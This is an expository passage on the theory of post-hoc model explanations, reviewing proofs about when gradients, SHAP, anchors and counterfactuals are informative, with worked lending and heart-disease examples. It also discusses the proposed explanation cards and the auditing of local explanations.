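Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start from what the recipient already knows. She knows that the model $f$ belongs to some set of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as all decision trees, and she knows its output for her own case $x_0$. The functions that fit this knowledge are

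$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

After she receives an explanation, only the functions that would also have produced it remain, which form a smaller set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is informative if this set is less complex than $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, not just smaller.

Complexity here means Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match random labels. Draw $n$ inputs at random and toss a coin for each to give it the label $\sigma_i = +1$ or $-1$. Then find the function in the set whose outputs match these labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that best match:

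$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\Big].$$

For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, a set that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, while a single function has a complexity of 0.

In a small invented example, a lender looks only at whether applicants have a job and whether they have savings, and answers +1 for "approve" or −1 for "refuse". The four kinds of applicant are equally common, and there are 16 possible classifiers. An applicant with a job but no savings is refused, which leaves eight classifiers. With $n = 1$, the complexity of this set is 3/4, because for the other three kinds of applicant some classifier in it matches the toss whichever way a coin lands, but all eight give the same answer for hers. If the lender adds that she would have got the loan with savings, four classifiers remain and the complexity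 drops to 1/2, so the counterfactual is informative.

An explanation can rule out some models without being informative. A decision tree's output is constant within each of its boxes, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the gradient is zero therefore rules out only the trees with a split exactly at the applicant's values, and the remaining trees can match coin tosses as well as before. Under this definition, a perfectly faithful explanation can also be uninformative. For example, if a lender repeats the prediction as its explanation, the explanation is faithful but the applicant learns nothing new from it.

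### Which explanations fail for which models

Günther and colleagues prove results for four kinds of explanation, and the answer depends heavily on what the recipient knows about the model:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions whose gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate; polynomials of limited degree with bounded coefficients |
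| Marginal SHAP | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual found by ordinary search | decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | | decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual proved to be the nearest one | | decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

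In the example with four kinds of applicant, an ordinary counterfactual revealed the model's answer for a quarter of all applicants. If savings are recorded as an exact amount, it reveals the answer only for that amount, which a random applicant has practically no chance of matching. A deep enough tree can approve at that amount and refuse immediately above and below it.

SHAP is a harder case because it averages over the whole dataset. The proof uses the fact that an applicant's marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. When features are continuous, almost nobody shares an exact value with her. A tree of unlimited depth can put each randomly drawn applicant in a tiny box that excludes those inputs, assign any output to each box, and adjust its other outputs to keep the average the same. Her SHAP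 values are therefore compatible with any model behaviour towards the people in the sample.

This failure also occurs for sums of one-feature trees, the models for which SHAP values most cleanly recover each feature's function at the input. SHAP gives the correct contribution of her income there, but the function for income may have a completely different value at the next higher income.

Matching features cause another failure. In the earlier example, a lender recorded every income twice, and marginal SHAP gave different values for models that agreed on every past applicant's score. Günther and colleagues consider nearly the same situation. If two features are always equal in real data and the recipient already knows the average output, someone can produce any SHAP values that the model class allows by changing the model only on inputs where the two features differ, which leaves every real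 prediction unchanged. The SHAP values then carry no information about how the model treats real applicants.

### What restores the information

Limits on the model are one remedy. Suppose an applicant learns that the output is 0.7 at an income of 0.7 and that the gradient there is 1. If the gradient can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of income, then a change of $h$ in income gives an output of

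$$0.7 + h \pm \tfrac{\beta}{2}h^2 .$$

With $\beta = 2$, the output at an income of 0.8 lies between 0.79 and 0.81. With $\beta = 200$, the margin is ±1, which covers every possible probability, so she has learned nothing about the output.

Limiting the gradient's size isn't enough, because the gradient could still change abruptly next to the applicant. Knowing that the model is nearly linear overall doesn't help either. For example, the function $x + 0.001\sin(5000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.001, but its gradient varies between −4 and 6.

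For trees, the remedy is to limit the depth. A tree with at most $K$ levels has at most $2^K$ boxes, so it eventually runs out of boxes to match the coin tosses while keeping the SHAP values fixed. The proof uses samples of at least $2^K$ inputs, which means eight for a tree of depth 3 but more than a billion for one of depth 30. The formal guarantee may therefore have little practical value for deep trees.

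The other remedy is to add to the explanation without changing the model. A provider could report the gradient together with a radius $r$ and a bound $\delta$, and certify that within this radius the gradients at any two points differ by at most $\delta$ times the distance between them. Günther and colleagues prove that this is informative for all differentiable functions with bounded gradients, which the gradient alone is not. Like an anchor with a precision of exactly 1, it is informative because it describes the model's behaviour in a whole region, and random applicants have some chance of falling into that region.

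### How far the proofs reach

All these results are about the worst model in a class. The peaked model exists, but lenders may not often train one, and neither paper's theorems estimate how often attributions for a trained network mislead readers. On ordinary data, attributions may do much better than guessing.

Further knowledge can also rule out the bad cases. Suppose the applicant knows that the output either only rises or only falls as income increases, but not which. If it falls, the 70% of people who earn less than she does must all get at least her 0.7, so the average must be at least 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. An average of 0.4, which makes her SHAP value 0.3, would therefore prove that the output rises with income. An average of 0.5 is just high enough that the output could fall. Readers usually know something of this kind, and people in the newsgroup experiments made good use of what they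 knew about religion. But this knowledge has to come from outside the explanation.

The definition of "informative" also leaves out how useful an explanation is to the applicant who receives it. A counterfactual found by ordinary search is correct about one exact application, and if she can submit exactly that application, she gets the loan, even though almost no other applicant learns anything from it. Günther and colleagues consider the related objection that local explanations are only meant to give reasons for a single decision. They reply that explanation methods compute these reasons from the model's behaviour on other inputs, and that nobody can judge a method formally from isolated explanations. This is a fair defence of their framework, but it doesn't show that the counterfactual is useless to her.

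Günther and colleagues go further than their theorems when they conclude that nobody can deduce anything tangible from current local explanations unless the developer vouches for a simple model or a stable explanation. Their proof for SHAP relies on continuous features, while many of a lender's features, such as type of housing, have a few fixed values. The same paper proves that SHAP is informative for functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid. But that proof uses only the fact that SHAP values reveal the model's average output, which tells an applicant very little. "Informative" is a low standard, and Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how much information an explanation carries.

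The negative results hold for single explanations, but Günther and colleagues argue that they extend to any number of explanations if each one is uninformative. They expect many explanations to help when each carries some information, for example in showing that a model relies on a spurious feature. The proofs don't assume bad intentions, so they also apply to a developer who computes exact explanations to find faults in her own model.

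Another reply to Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is to give up the properties it requires. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two attributions is correct is usually the wrong question, because choosing a method means choosing which properties to keep. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the usual lists of required properties too restrictive. They first define attributions for the simplest models, functions that are 1 inside a region and 0 outside it, and then build up to more complex ones. The plain gradient isn't complete, and it distinguishes the lender's two models, with a slope of 1 for the straight one and −2 for the peaked one. But as the sine example shows, it can be badly wrong about anything more than a tiny change.

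Several other proofs show weaknesses that don't depend on unusual model classes. Amoukou and Brunel (2025) find in *Regional Explanations* that Shapley values and LIME can credit locally irrelevant features even when computation is exact and features are independent. The misleading SHAP scores that Létoffé and colleagues demonstrated on a small regression tree also occur in models with smooth outputs, so a tree's sudden jumps aren't their only cause. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, formally checked by computer, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated.

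*Explainable AI needs formalization* raises a different complaint. It reports that SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to suppressor variables, such as the pure-noise feature that a model could subtract in the remove-and-retrain example. These explanations mislead someone who wants to learn about the disease or the loan market, but they describe the model correctly.

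### Explanation cards

In October 2026, several of the same researchers proposed a practical response in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026). They want providers to give each explanation a card that lists which conclusions the recipient can and can't draw from it. The provider has access to the model, so it can check these conclusions before listing them.

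Their opening example is a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year. In two years she will have the money, but she will also be 34 and have a higher income, and the counterfactual covers neither change. She assumes that more savings can only help and that the advice will still hold if her other circumstances change slightly. She may also assume that the bank would give similar people the same advice.

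Each assumption corresponds to a condition that the bank can check. The counterfactual is stable if the model approves everyone in some box around it. It is stable around the input if the model refuses everyone in some box around the applicant but would approve them all after the same change. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if and only if it has at least one of these kinds of stability. Knowing only that more savings can't hurt an applicant isn't enough to make it informative.

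They wrote a sample card for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advising the applicant to open a savings account with 100 marks. The advice stays valid for any larger amount, whatever her housing, but only if she doesn't open a checking account. A change in her job or number of dependents may also alter the decision. An ordinary counterfactual would have left out the condition about the checking account, which an applicant might well open while trying to put her finances in order.

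The card for SHAP is for a doctor who wants to understand a model's prediction of heart disease. The patient is 43, and age has a SHAP value of −0.22. On a plot of many patients, the SHAP value of age goes up with age, so the doctor may conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older. An invented model with two yes-or-no features shows why that can be wrong. Suppose that all four kinds of patient are equally common and the model gives them these risks:

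| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| No chest pain on exercise | 0 | 0.8 |
| Chest pain on exercise | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Among patients with chest pain, the SHAP value of age rises from −0.025 for younger patients to +0.025 for older ones, although the predicted risk falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The fall is reflected in the SHAP value of chest pain, which also depends on age and drops from 0.175 to −0.075.

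To detect this, the card's program takes the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and forms a box around them. It changes the age of each patient in the box, runs the model again, and draws the largest and smallest resulting changes in risk as two dotted lines on the plot. The doctor can read the plot as the effect of age on the prediction in this region if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

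Günther and colleagues also prove that if each SHAP value in a region depends almost entirely on its own feature, the model there is close to a sum of one-feature functions. If other features account for at most $\varepsilon$ of each SHAP value's variance, the mean squared error of such a sum is at most $d^2\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of features. This bound quickly becomes loose as the number of features grows. With ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the root mean squared error could be as large as 0.1.

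If an explanation is valid only in a tiny region, a card can't change that, but the recipient will at least learn of the limit. The counterfactual card is short and readable, but Günther and colleagues admit that the SHAP card is technical even for a doctor. They suggest that cards could help providers meet their duty under the AI Act to make high-risk systems understandable to the organisations that use them. Those organisations could then use the card to write the explanation they owe affected people under Article 86. Günther and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people who read a card draw fewer wrong conclusions.

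Applicants also have to trust the lender to report the regions correctly. A refused applicant who has only their own explanation has nothing to compare it with. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an outside auditor or a group of users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and check whether these are consistent. An explanation that covers a large region is easier to check this way, because more of the pooled cases fall inside it.
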